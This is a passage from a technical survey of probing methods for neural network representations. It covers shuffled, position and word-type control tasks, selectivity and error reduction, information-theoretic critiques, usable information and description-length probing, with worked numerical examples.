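States early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance by estimating a state's position and predicting the success rate there. The "origin" control gives each position one random label, the same in every question, so a probe can succeed only by identifying positions. The "within-position" control shuffles the real labels across questions at each position. This keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed there. The table gives the average AUC over 25 tasks, such as arithmetic and logic puzzles, at one late layer of each model.

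| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

A probe that identified every position would get an AUC of 1 on the origin control, but its score on the within-position control would be limited by how much success rates differ between positions. The within-position score is therefore the more direct estimate of how much position contributes to the real result. By this estimate, position contributes about 15 per cent of the margin over chance in LLaMA and 11 per cent in Qwen.

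Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For multistep arithmetic in LLaMA, the within-position control reached 0.70, against 0.88 for the real labels. On questions about causal judgement, Qwen's probe scored 0.52 with real labels and 0.55 on the origin control, so it detected position better than it performed the intended task. Mehrafarin and Konstas reused the regularisation they had chosen for the real labels, which may have lowered the control scores somewhat, whereas Jalal-Kamali chose it anew for every shuffle.

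Neither control preserves how easy each question is. If most states recover the answer to an easy question but few do for a hard one, a probe can gain accuracy by recognising easy questions. Shuffling labels among questions removes both this advantage and any real difference between recovering and failed states. One could test for a difference within a single chain by sliding each chain's labels along it, which would keep the runs of identical labels and the question's success rate.

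### A label that is itself smooth

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* used a shuffled baseline when probing a robot-control model for task progress, defined as the share of an episode that remains. The label at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps is $1 - t/T$, so it falls linearly from 1 to 0. A linear probe on the model's first layer predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels across all episodes and steps and trained probes of increasing size. They kept all frames of an episode on the same side of the split so that probes could not match test frames to neighbouring training frames. The gap between real and shuffled labels remained large even for the largest probes, and the researchers took this to mean that decodable progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

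The outcome was almost certain in advance. Progress values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with permuted labels no probe can be expected to beat a constant guess of 0.5, which has an average error of 0.25. Any representation that changes consistently over an episode would produce a gap in error between real and permuted labels.

Elapsed time alone can give a very high score. Suppose half the episodes last 80 steps and half last 120. At step 40, the share of the episode remaining is 0.5 in a short episode and 0.67 in a long one, and a predictor given only the step number would output 0.58. Its $R^2$ over all steps is 0.91. Swapping whole label series between episodes would preserve this relation to the step number, so it is a much stricter control.

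The model's input is only the current camera images, the robot's own position readings and an instruction, so it can estimate elapsed time only from how far the scene has typically changed by then, which is close to what progress means. The paper acknowledges that its label mixes time and progress. When a robot gets stuck, time passes without progress. When the researchers blurred or covered parts of the camera image, the predicted progress stalled while time went on. This is some evidence against a pure time signal, although the altered images may simply have disrupted the probe.

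The probe's prediction barely changed when the instruction named a different object. The paper infers that this probe relies on vision, not language. But in a separate test of behaviour, the robot still reached for the original object in all ten episodes after such a change. A probe that correctly tracked what the robot was doing would therefore also have kept the same prediction.

### Three representations and four tests

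A small example shows which tests can separate smoothness from category information. A recording has 1,000 moments in 20 blocks of 50. Ten blocks belong to each of two categories, in random order. We consider three representations:

- Drift only: the representation moves along a smooth curve that never comes back close to itself.
- Category only: one activation is high for one category and low for the other, with a little random noise.
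- Drift and category: the representation contains both, and the difference between the categories is larger than any distance along the curve.

The classifier gives each test moment the label of its nearest neighbour in the training data. The first three tests train on a random 80 per cent of the moments. The last test holds out two whole blocks at a time, one from each category. These are the expected accuracies in per cent.

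| Representation | Raw accuracy | Example shuffle | Random block labels | Held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 99 | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| Category only | 100 | 50 | 55 | 100 |
| Drift and category | 100 | 50 | Over 99 | 100 |

Raw accuracy and the example shuffle give nearly the same results for all three representations, but random block labels reveal the drift. If a representation contains only category information, a nearest-neighbour probe scores 55% on these labels rather than 50%, because the nearest neighbour comes from the same block one time in ten and otherwise has the right label half the time. A linear probe would score about 62%, because it learns whichever random label is more common among a category's ten blocks.

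When a representation contains both drift and category information, the real labels score 100 and the random block labels over 99. The random-block score measures how well smoothness alone can predict labels. When smoothness already gives almost perfect accuracy, category information can add almost nothing to the score, so a small gap does not show that category information is absent. Holding out whole blocks removes the close neighbours, and the drift-only representation then falls to 50 while the combined one stays at 100.

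Researchers can also combine the methods by repeating the held-out analysis with random block labels to see how often chance alone would produce the observed score. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 blocks, which gives enough possible labellings for this test.

A low held-out score is weaker evidence than a high one. If the drift were much larger than the difference between the categories, the nearest neighbour would usually come from an adjacent block, whatever its category. Accuracy could then be close to 50 per cent even though another classifier might find the category. A linear probe, for example, can give the drift a small weight if it has enough blocks to train on.

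A high held-out score is evidence of category information only if the categories come in random order. If all ten blocks of one category came before all ten of the other, each category would in effect have a single long block, as in the 2017 EEG study. Most held-out blocks would then have neighbours of their own category on both sides, and the drift-only representation would score 95 per cent when one block is held out at a time. Random block labels would average about 50 per cent, so the result would look significant.

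## Control tasks and selectivity

In text, the uses of one word form a group, much like the moments of a recording block. "Walked" is almost always a verb, so a part-of-speech probe can do well by recognising the word and recalling its usual tag. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. Many probing studies have since adopted their terms, but some apply them to a different test.

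### One random label for each word

Hewitt and Liang distinguish a word type, such as "walk", from its occurrences in a text. For each type $v$ they draw a random label $C(v)$, choosing each tag with a probability equal to its frequency in the real data. Every occurrence of the word gets that label, in both the training and test data. If the label for "walk" is "preposition", the word counts as a preposition in every sentence.

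A control task has to meet two requirements. It needs structure, which means that the label depends only on the word type. It also needs randomness, which means that each type's label is an independent draw. Grammar and meaning therefore don't help the probe, which has to recognise the word and have memorised its label. For words missing from the training data it can only guess. If a share $s$ of the test words also occur in training, and guesses on the rest are right with probability $c$, the expected control accuracy can't exceed

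$$s + (1 - s)\,c.$$

With $s = 0.97$ and $c = 0.1$, the ceiling is 97.3 per cent. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task, since no representation contains the random labels. But the probe can identify the word from its representation. The control label is a random group-constant label, with the word as the group, so control accuracy depends both on the probe's capacity to store arbitrary labels and on how close a word's vectors are to each other relative to their distance from other words' vectors.

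A small case shows how this differs from shuffling the labels example by example. Suppose a text contains 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, all equally common, and each word occurs many times. One representation has only a separate activation for each word. Another has a single activation, high for nouns and low for verbs. These are a linear probe's expected accuracies in per cent.

| Representation | Real labels | Control task | Example shuffle | Real labels, new words |
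|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity only | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Category only | 100 | 51 | 50 | 100 |

The example shuffle gives both representations a margin of 50 points because it breaks up the groups, so memorising words no longer helps. The control task keeps the groups and gives a selectivity of 0 for the first representation and 49 for the second. A grouped split, with new words in the test data, leads to the same conclusion.

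### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first recurrent layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes each word's vector from the whole sentence. They trained the probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations. One task was to predict which of 45 tags a word had.

The other task was to find the word that a given word depends on, such as "barked" for "dog" in "the dog barked". Because sentences differ in length, the control version randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The probe for this task was bilinear instead of linear, and scored a pair of words as $h_j^\top A h_i$. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

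| Task and probe | Setting | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | Default (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | Dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
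| | Weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | Default (1,000 units) | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | Dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | Weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The paper's text lists a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but its table lists 6.6. The table is almost certainly right, because 16.7 is the value for dropout, and a separate run with the default settings gave 6.7.

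The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer differ by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random labels. The larger probe can memorise an arbitrary label for nearly every word, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that the layer groups words by part of speech. But the linear probe also gets 71.2 per cent of the random labels right, so a simple probe can memorise a lot too.

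Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes less able to memorise. The most effective method for tags was to limit the rank of the linear probe's weight matrix, or the size of the hidden layer, to 10. This lowered real accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped with dependencies. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it made the hidden-layer probes for tags slightly less selective. Hewitt and Liang conclude that well-chosen settings always did considerably better than dropout, but in their table the bilinear probe's selectivity was 16.7 with dropout and 7.9 with the chosen setting.

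Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences also raised selectivity for tags. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the probe needing fewer examples to learn general rules than to memorise labels. But part of the gain is automatic, because fewer training sentences contain fewer word types, which lowers the maximum control accuracy but not the maximum real accuracy. For dependencies, cutting the data significantly lowered real accuracy.

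The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The hidden-layer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself created this distinction by combining separate cues for names and plurals. They generally recommend selective probes, though critics argue on information-theoretic grounds that a probe shouldn't be penalized for being powerful. For dependencies, Hewitt and Liang accept that a less selective probe may be worth using, because the bilinear probe seems to miss some of the information.

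### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

Several earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gives higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second, but the second layer has higher selectivity. The table below also includes an untrained recurrent network that runs on ELMo's basic word vectors. The table's last two columns contain alternative scores calculated from Hewitt and Liang's accuracies.

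| Probe and representation | Real | Control | Selectivity | Error reduction | Selectivity ÷ control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Hidden layer, untrained network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Hidden layer, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
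| Hidden layer, second layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 on the control task's random tags. The second layer's selectivity is therefore higher only because accuracy on the control task is lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it to predict tags. This would explain why accuracy on real tags is slightly higher at the first layer even if that layer doesn't represent part of speech better.

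The comparison with the untrained network is more informative. The second layer's accuracy is barely higher than that network's, and slightly lower with the hidden-layer probe. But words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so to keep nearly the same tag accuracy it must make up for the loss with other information about part of speech. Hewitt and Liang go too far when they write that probes on this layer can't rely on word identity in the same way and must use emergent properties, because a linear probe on it still gets 65.2 per cent of the random labels right.

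How the first two layers compare depends on the formula. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) define probe error reduction as one minus the ratio of the real task's error to the control task's error. If $a$ is the real accuracy and $c$ the control accuracy, this is

$$1 - \frac{1-a}{1-c} = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

Error reduction is thus selectivity divided by its maximum possible value. When control accuracy is 92.8 per cent, selectivity can't exceed 7.2 points, however good the representation is. On this scale, the two ELMo layers tie at 0.90 with the linear probe, and the second layer keeps its lead only with the hidden-layer probe.

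Error reduction also works for numerical predictions, where there is no accuracy to subtract. Liétard and colleagues used it for probes that predict the coordinates of cities and countries from language models' vectors. The probes' errors were 35 to 67 per cent lower than the control error, but their predictions were still off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average. Predictions can therefore be poor even when the error reduction is large. When a linear probe predicted countries' populations, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models but also the largest error reduction, 0.372, because its control error was so high.

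*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) instead divides the difference by control accuracy, and treats values above 0.5 as a sign of genuine linguistic patterns. The accuracy needed to reach this threshold depends on the task. If the control is at chance, a probe needs 75 per cent accuracy on two equally common categories, but only 15 per cent on ten.

### Constant labels and negative selectivity

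If every word in a dataset has the label "noun", selectivity is correctly zero. The control labels follow the distribution of the real labels, so they are all "noun" too, and the probe scores 100 per cent on both tasks. Error reduction is undefined in this case because it is zero divided by zero.

This result depends on how the researcher draws the control labels. In a footnote, Hewitt and Liang call the exact distribution unimportant, which is reasonable for their 45 tags but not for a label that hardly varies. If the researcher drew control labels for the all-noun dataset uniformly from 12 parts of speech, a probe that ignores the representation would score about 8 per cent on the control task and 100 per cent on the real one, giving it a selectivity of 92 points.

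A milder version of this problem occurs in *Cosine Misleads*, which gives each of 191 multiple-choice questions a random answer from A to D with equal probability. The correct answer is A for 71 of the questions, so always answering A scores 37.2 per cent on the real labels but is expected to score only 25 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 12 points. The paper reports that the answer can be decoded from the state in which the model produces it, but not from an earlier vector that the model feeds back to itself. This main finding still holds after correcting for the imbalance. In four of five model variants, probes on the earlier vector scored between 32.5 and 35.6 per cent, less than always answering A.

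Even with the right distribution, a single random assignment of control labels can be unrepresentative, because a few words make up much of any text. "The" is about one word in twenty in English. If it is assigned an otherwise rare label, the control labels no longer have the intended proportions, so it's safer to average results over several random assignments.

Selectivity can also be negative. The hidden-layer probe for dependencies scored −0.7 on ELMo's first layer and −9.0 on the untrained network. In the control task, the probe has to memorize one of three rules for each word, which can be easier than predicting the structure of a sentence.

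In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed 19 published training snapshots of each of two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, for 12 properties, with word-type control tasks. Two properties had negative selectivity at every snapshot of both models: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties vary with the sentence, whereas the random label depends only on the word's identity, which a linear probe can easily read from the activations. The random label is therefore easier to predict than the real one.

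Negative selectivity doesn't show that the representation lacks the property. On ELMo, the hidden-layer probe with a selectivity of −0.7 found 92.3 per cent of the dependencies. In the Pythia models, selectivity for distance and depth stayed below zero but rose steadily during training, so the probes were extracting more information about both properties.

The same study contains the opposite case in five properties that are statistics of word sequences, such as how common a token is. Wang and colleagues put different tokens or token sequences in the training and test data for these properties. Memorisation then doesn't help, and the control probe does worse than a constant guess, so its $R^2$ is negative. Subtracting this negative score makes selectivity higher than the real score, and above 1 for some properties. The real score on new types is easier to interpret than selectivity in these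 cases.

### Shuffles called control tasks

Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without requiring the same word to keep its label. Shuffling the labels fits that definition, and several studies do this. Liétard and colleagues randomly permuted the labels for a probe that predicts whether two countries share a border. Control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, so selectivity was approximately accuracy minus 0.5. The small differences in control accuracy still changed the ranking. BERT had higher accuracy than Word2Vec (0.856 against 0.849) but lower selectivity (0.34 against 0.36).

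*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses random labels instead of word-type control tasks, and states that these labels don't measure the probe's capacity. It limits capacity directly by using only linear probes. Accuracy on the random labels stayed near chance at every point analysed, so selectivity tracked raw accuracy. For properties that one model builds up in its first layer, selectivity rose by 26.7 points across that layer, and raw accuracy would have shown nearly the same increase.

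A control task needs groups that recur, so shuffling the labels is sometimes the only option. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for tagging words but not for classifying news articles by topic. If each article appears only once, giving each one a random label amounts to a shuffle. For news topics, they instead compared their probes with probes on an untrained network. They did the same for names of people and places, because these can span several words and it was unclear which unit should keep its random label.

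Jiang reports selectivity for networks that read strings of brackets or digits, using controls that swap whole label series between sequences. On the bracket task, a probe given only the position would score 0.242. The control probes averaged between 0.242 and 0.243, while the real probes reached 1.000. This control measures how much position contributes, but not how much the probe could memorise, because a new sequence's random labels are unrelated to anything in the training data.

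*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) confuses memorising training examples with memorising groups. It trained probes with 1,024 hidden units and counted how often the right answer was among a probe's ten best guesses. Of the 591 probes that scored at least 95 per cent on their training examples, 426 fell below 50 per cent on test examples. The paper says Hewitt and Liang's control task was designed to detect exactly this gap, but ordinary held-out accuracy already reveals it. The hidden-layer probe on ELMo was a problem because the labels it had memorised were still 92.8 per cent correct on new sentences.

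*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, argues that control tasks don't apply to its probes because a probe given only a token's identity, not its letters, has no basis for the answer. This is true for words the probe hasn't seen. But "strawberry" always contains three r's, so a probe can memorise the count if the word is in both the training and test data. The study also assumes that its linear probe has little capacity to memorise, but the 71.2 per cent on ELMo makes this doubtful.

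### Selectivity in current language models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) use selectivity to reinterpret high probing accuracy. They probed 25 language models, in six languages altogether, for a word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its lemma, the dictionary form. Linear probes predicted the lemma with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in early layers, and inflection with roughly 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy in all layers. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages but close to zero for the lemma. Li and Subramani conclude from this difference that models memorise lemmas but learn general rules for inflection.

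The result for lemmas is weaker evidence about the models than this suggests. "Walked" has the lemma "walk" in every sentence, so the real labels are attached to words just as the control labels are. Only a handful of word forms share a lemma, so the probe can generalize little from one word to another. Selectivity would probably be low for any representation from which a probe can identify words. The result for inflection is more informative because thousands of verbs share the past tense, although a word's inflection is also largely fixed. High selectivity shows that these verbs' vectors have something in common that the vectors of a random set of words lack.

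Aduah and Meyer used selectivity as their main measure when probing seven models for part of speech in six African languages. Selectivity was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo, and it was low in the early layers and highest in the deeper ones. They take this rise as evidence that syntactic information is concentrated in the middle and later layers. But selectivity can also rise because words become harder to recognise, as in ELMo, so real and control accuracy have to be compared separately across layers to tell which is changing.

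The origin control that Mehrafarin and Konstas used for reasoning steps is a control task that uses positions instead of words. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 25 tasks in LLaMA and for all except causal judgement in Qwen. LLaMA's probe had a higher AUC on multistep arithmetic (0.88) than on ordering seven objects (0.83), but its selectivity was lower on arithmetic (0.13) than on ordering (0.25).

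This control doesn't work when a probe trained on one task is tested on another, because the random labels of the two tasks are unrelated. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead used the control that shuffles real labels within each position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only 0.518 and 0.507 on other tasks in the two models. Probes trained on the real labels did better than these controls in 581 of 600 task pairs in LLaMA and 587 in Qwen, so position explains little of what carries over between tasks.

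Wang and colleagues asked when each property becomes decodable during training, and selectivity made little difference to the answer. The control scores hardly changed over time, so subtracting them mostly lowered the whole curve without changing where it rose fastest. When they used raw scores instead, their conclusion about the order of events changed in two of 24 combinations of model and property.

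The control mattered more for their other measure, which is how strongly the model's training loss responds to changes along a probe's directions compared with random directions. When they trained part-of-speech probes on 1/64 of the data, this measure typically peaked about three times as high as with all the data, although the language model was the same. After they subtracted the control probe's value, the peak was typically within 6 per cent of its full-data value.

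## Objections to control tasks, and description length as an alternative

Control tasks penalise probes that memorise well. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size. Their argument also implies that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network.

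### Probing as a measure of information

Let $T$ be a word's label, such as its part of speech, $R$ the word's vector and $S$ the sentence. The argument has four premises:

1. To probe $R$ for $T$ is to estimate the mutual information $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$.
2. Subtracting a probe's expected cross-entropy from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on this information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.
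3. Processing can't add information about the label, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
4. A network such as BERT, a 2018 language model, gives every word in every sentence a different vector. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the sentence from the vector, so the network loses no information either.

If probing measures mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the structure. If processing neither adds nor loses information, the representation $R$ contains exactly as much information about the label $T$ as the sentence $S$ does, so $I(T;R) = I(T;S)$ and a perfect probe measures a fact about language.

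The bound in the second premise is sound, but it applies to cross-entropy, and a more accurate probe can have higher cross-entropy, as in *Cosine Misleads*.

The assumption that every vector is different has gained support since 2020. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that it holds with probability one for a standard class of language models. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random weights almost surely fall outside it. Some weights give the two texts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere, and random weights almost surely give them different vectors too. Training by gradient descent preserves this. In billions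 of comparisons on six models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two texts with the same vector.

Their theorem covers models that read from left to right, so it doesn't cover BERT. In left-to-right models, a word's vector depends only on the text up to that word, so it may hold less information about the label than the whole sentence does. The theorem also covers networks with random weights, so measuring mutual information would not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. They differ in how hard the information is to extract. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) puts it, only one text matches the hidden states, and "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently".

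### Usable information

The weak premise is therefore that probing estimates mutual information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Conditional probing* with an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, although nobody can read the topic without the key. They conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

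They instead use usable information, which limits the predictors to a family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](T)\right].$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without access to $R$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does.

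Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation. They call it "ease of extraction", knew of almost no attempt to define it, and recommend it as the goal of future work. Their own measurements show how much it matters. They compared a word's BERT vector with a control function $\mathbf{c}(R)$, which reduces the vector to the word's identity and looks up a fixed vector for that word. The gain is

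$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R)),$$

which they estimated by training a separate probe on each kind of vector and subtracting the cross-entropies. One set of fixed vectors came from fastText, a system trained on large amounts of text. The other was one-hot, with a separate dimension for each word. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech, in bits, for four of their eleven languages.

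| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

In theory, the gain can't be negative, because BERT's vector also identifies the word. But BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data. The two fixed vectors also both identify the word, so perfect probes would do equally well on them, yet in English one leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the other 0.64. So these figures depend heavily on how easily a probe can learn from each representation.

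Hewitt and colleagues use conditional probing to measure what a representation adds to a fixed word vector. They compare a probe that gets both the vector and the representation with one that gets the vector alone. Comparing the representation on its own with the vector can miss what the representation adds. For example, a representation that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", would do worse than the vector because few words are ambiguous.

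For part of speech in ELMo, the ordinary comparison with fixed word vectors gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's deficit was therefore information already in the word vectors. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity had distorted the comparison between layers. However, the first layer still scores higher under conditional probing, whereas selectivity ranked the second layer higher.

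Usable information depends on the choice of probe family. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use symmetry to restrict that choice. Under mild conditions, if two models always produce the same output scores, an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. They argue that a family of probes should therefore be unaffected by such maps. If the family must also be finite-dimensional, its scores must be all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the family of degree 1.

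This is a better reason than habit for using linear probes, but it doesn't determine what degree a probe should have. On an agreement task, a restricted probe of degree 2 had an AUC 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than a linear probe. A finite number of dimensions also doesn't prevent memorisation, since a linear probe can fit any labelling of a few thousand examples if the layer is wide enough.

### What the control task penalises

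Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. It gives every word a single label, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity of real language. They point out that a lookup table of the training words, with no trained weights, solves the task as well as any probe can. Finally, they ask why researchers should penalise memorisation when learning a language involves memorising many words.

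The objection about ambiguity is correct and can affect the result. On ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word a fixed vector, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 per cent on real tags and 96.3 on random ones. Part of this negative selectivity comes from words whose real tag depends on the sentence, because a fixed vector can't determine which tag applies. The objection about memorisation is weaker. People do memorise words, but the probe memorises labels that the researcher supplied, which is no evidence that the network groups the words by category.

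Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between a rich representation and a capable probe. They decompose the probe's loss as

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}.$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the mutual information is at least the entropy of the tags minus the expected loss. If the entropy is 3.6 bits and the expected loss is 0.3, the representation holds at least 3.3 bits about the tags, however capable the probe. They argue that the loss can be low either because the mutual information is high or because the divergence is small, but the formula supports a narrower point. When two representations have different losses, the reason may be that the probe fits one of them better.

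Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If the random labels are independent of the representation and have the same entropy as the real ones, the difference in loss between the two tasks is

$$I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}},$$

and the estimated gain contains the same kind of error. Independence holds for labels shuffled example by example. In a control task, however, each word keeps its label, so any vector that identifies the word also determines the label. The difference is then

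$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - H(T \mid R),$$

which depends mainly on how badly the probe learns the random labels.

Their experiments don't settle the matter. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18, but that only shows that all these rankings agree poorly.

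#### A prompt that learns random labels

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a counterexample. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and had it predict the tag as the next token. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the sentence. They compared the accuracy of this method, in per cent, with that of a small neural network and a linear probe, then repeated all three tests on GPT-2 with random weights.

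| Network | Probe | Real tags | Random word labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | Small neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Untrained | Prompt | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Untrained | Small neural network | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Untrained | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the trained model, the prompt has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it memorises most. Yet on the untrained model it learns almost nothing, scoring close to the 12.58 it would get by always guessing the most common tag. Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. Results from the other two probes support this, as both are less accurate on random labels when the network is untrained.

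GPT-2's training made words easier to recognise, and the prefix could attach labels to them. The prefix also influences the computation in every layer, so the 74.48 per cent partly reflects what GPT-2 can do with an instruction, not only what its vectors contain.

The untrained prompt's selectivity of 5.48 has another cause, which is that the most common label covers 12.58 per cent of the real data but only 6.58 per cent of the control data. Relative to these baselines, the prompt did slightly better on the random labels than on the real ones.

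### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring ease of extraction in bits. Suppose Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so labels that the probe predicts correctly and confidently take few bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the code must also include the extra bits this requires.

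The online code does so without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training method. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of categories. Both train the probe on these labels, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next portion. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all $n$ labels. The total is

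$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the representations, $y$ for the labels, $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, and $t_S = n$.

Suppose two tasks each use 1,600 examples in two categories. In task A, the labels follow a simple rule that holds for all words. In task B, each word has its own random label.

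| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B | Total bits, A | Total bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 30 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 40 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 40 | 160 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | 80 |
| All | | | | 290 | 570 |

After training on 800 labels, the probe would score the same on both tasks in an ordinary test, but B's code is almost twice as long because the probe needed more examples to reach that score. Voita and Titov treat the bits in excess of the final probe's loss as the description length of the model. At 0.1 bits per label, the final probe's loss would be 160 bits, which leaves 130 for the model in A and 410 in B.

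#### Random labels and untrained networks

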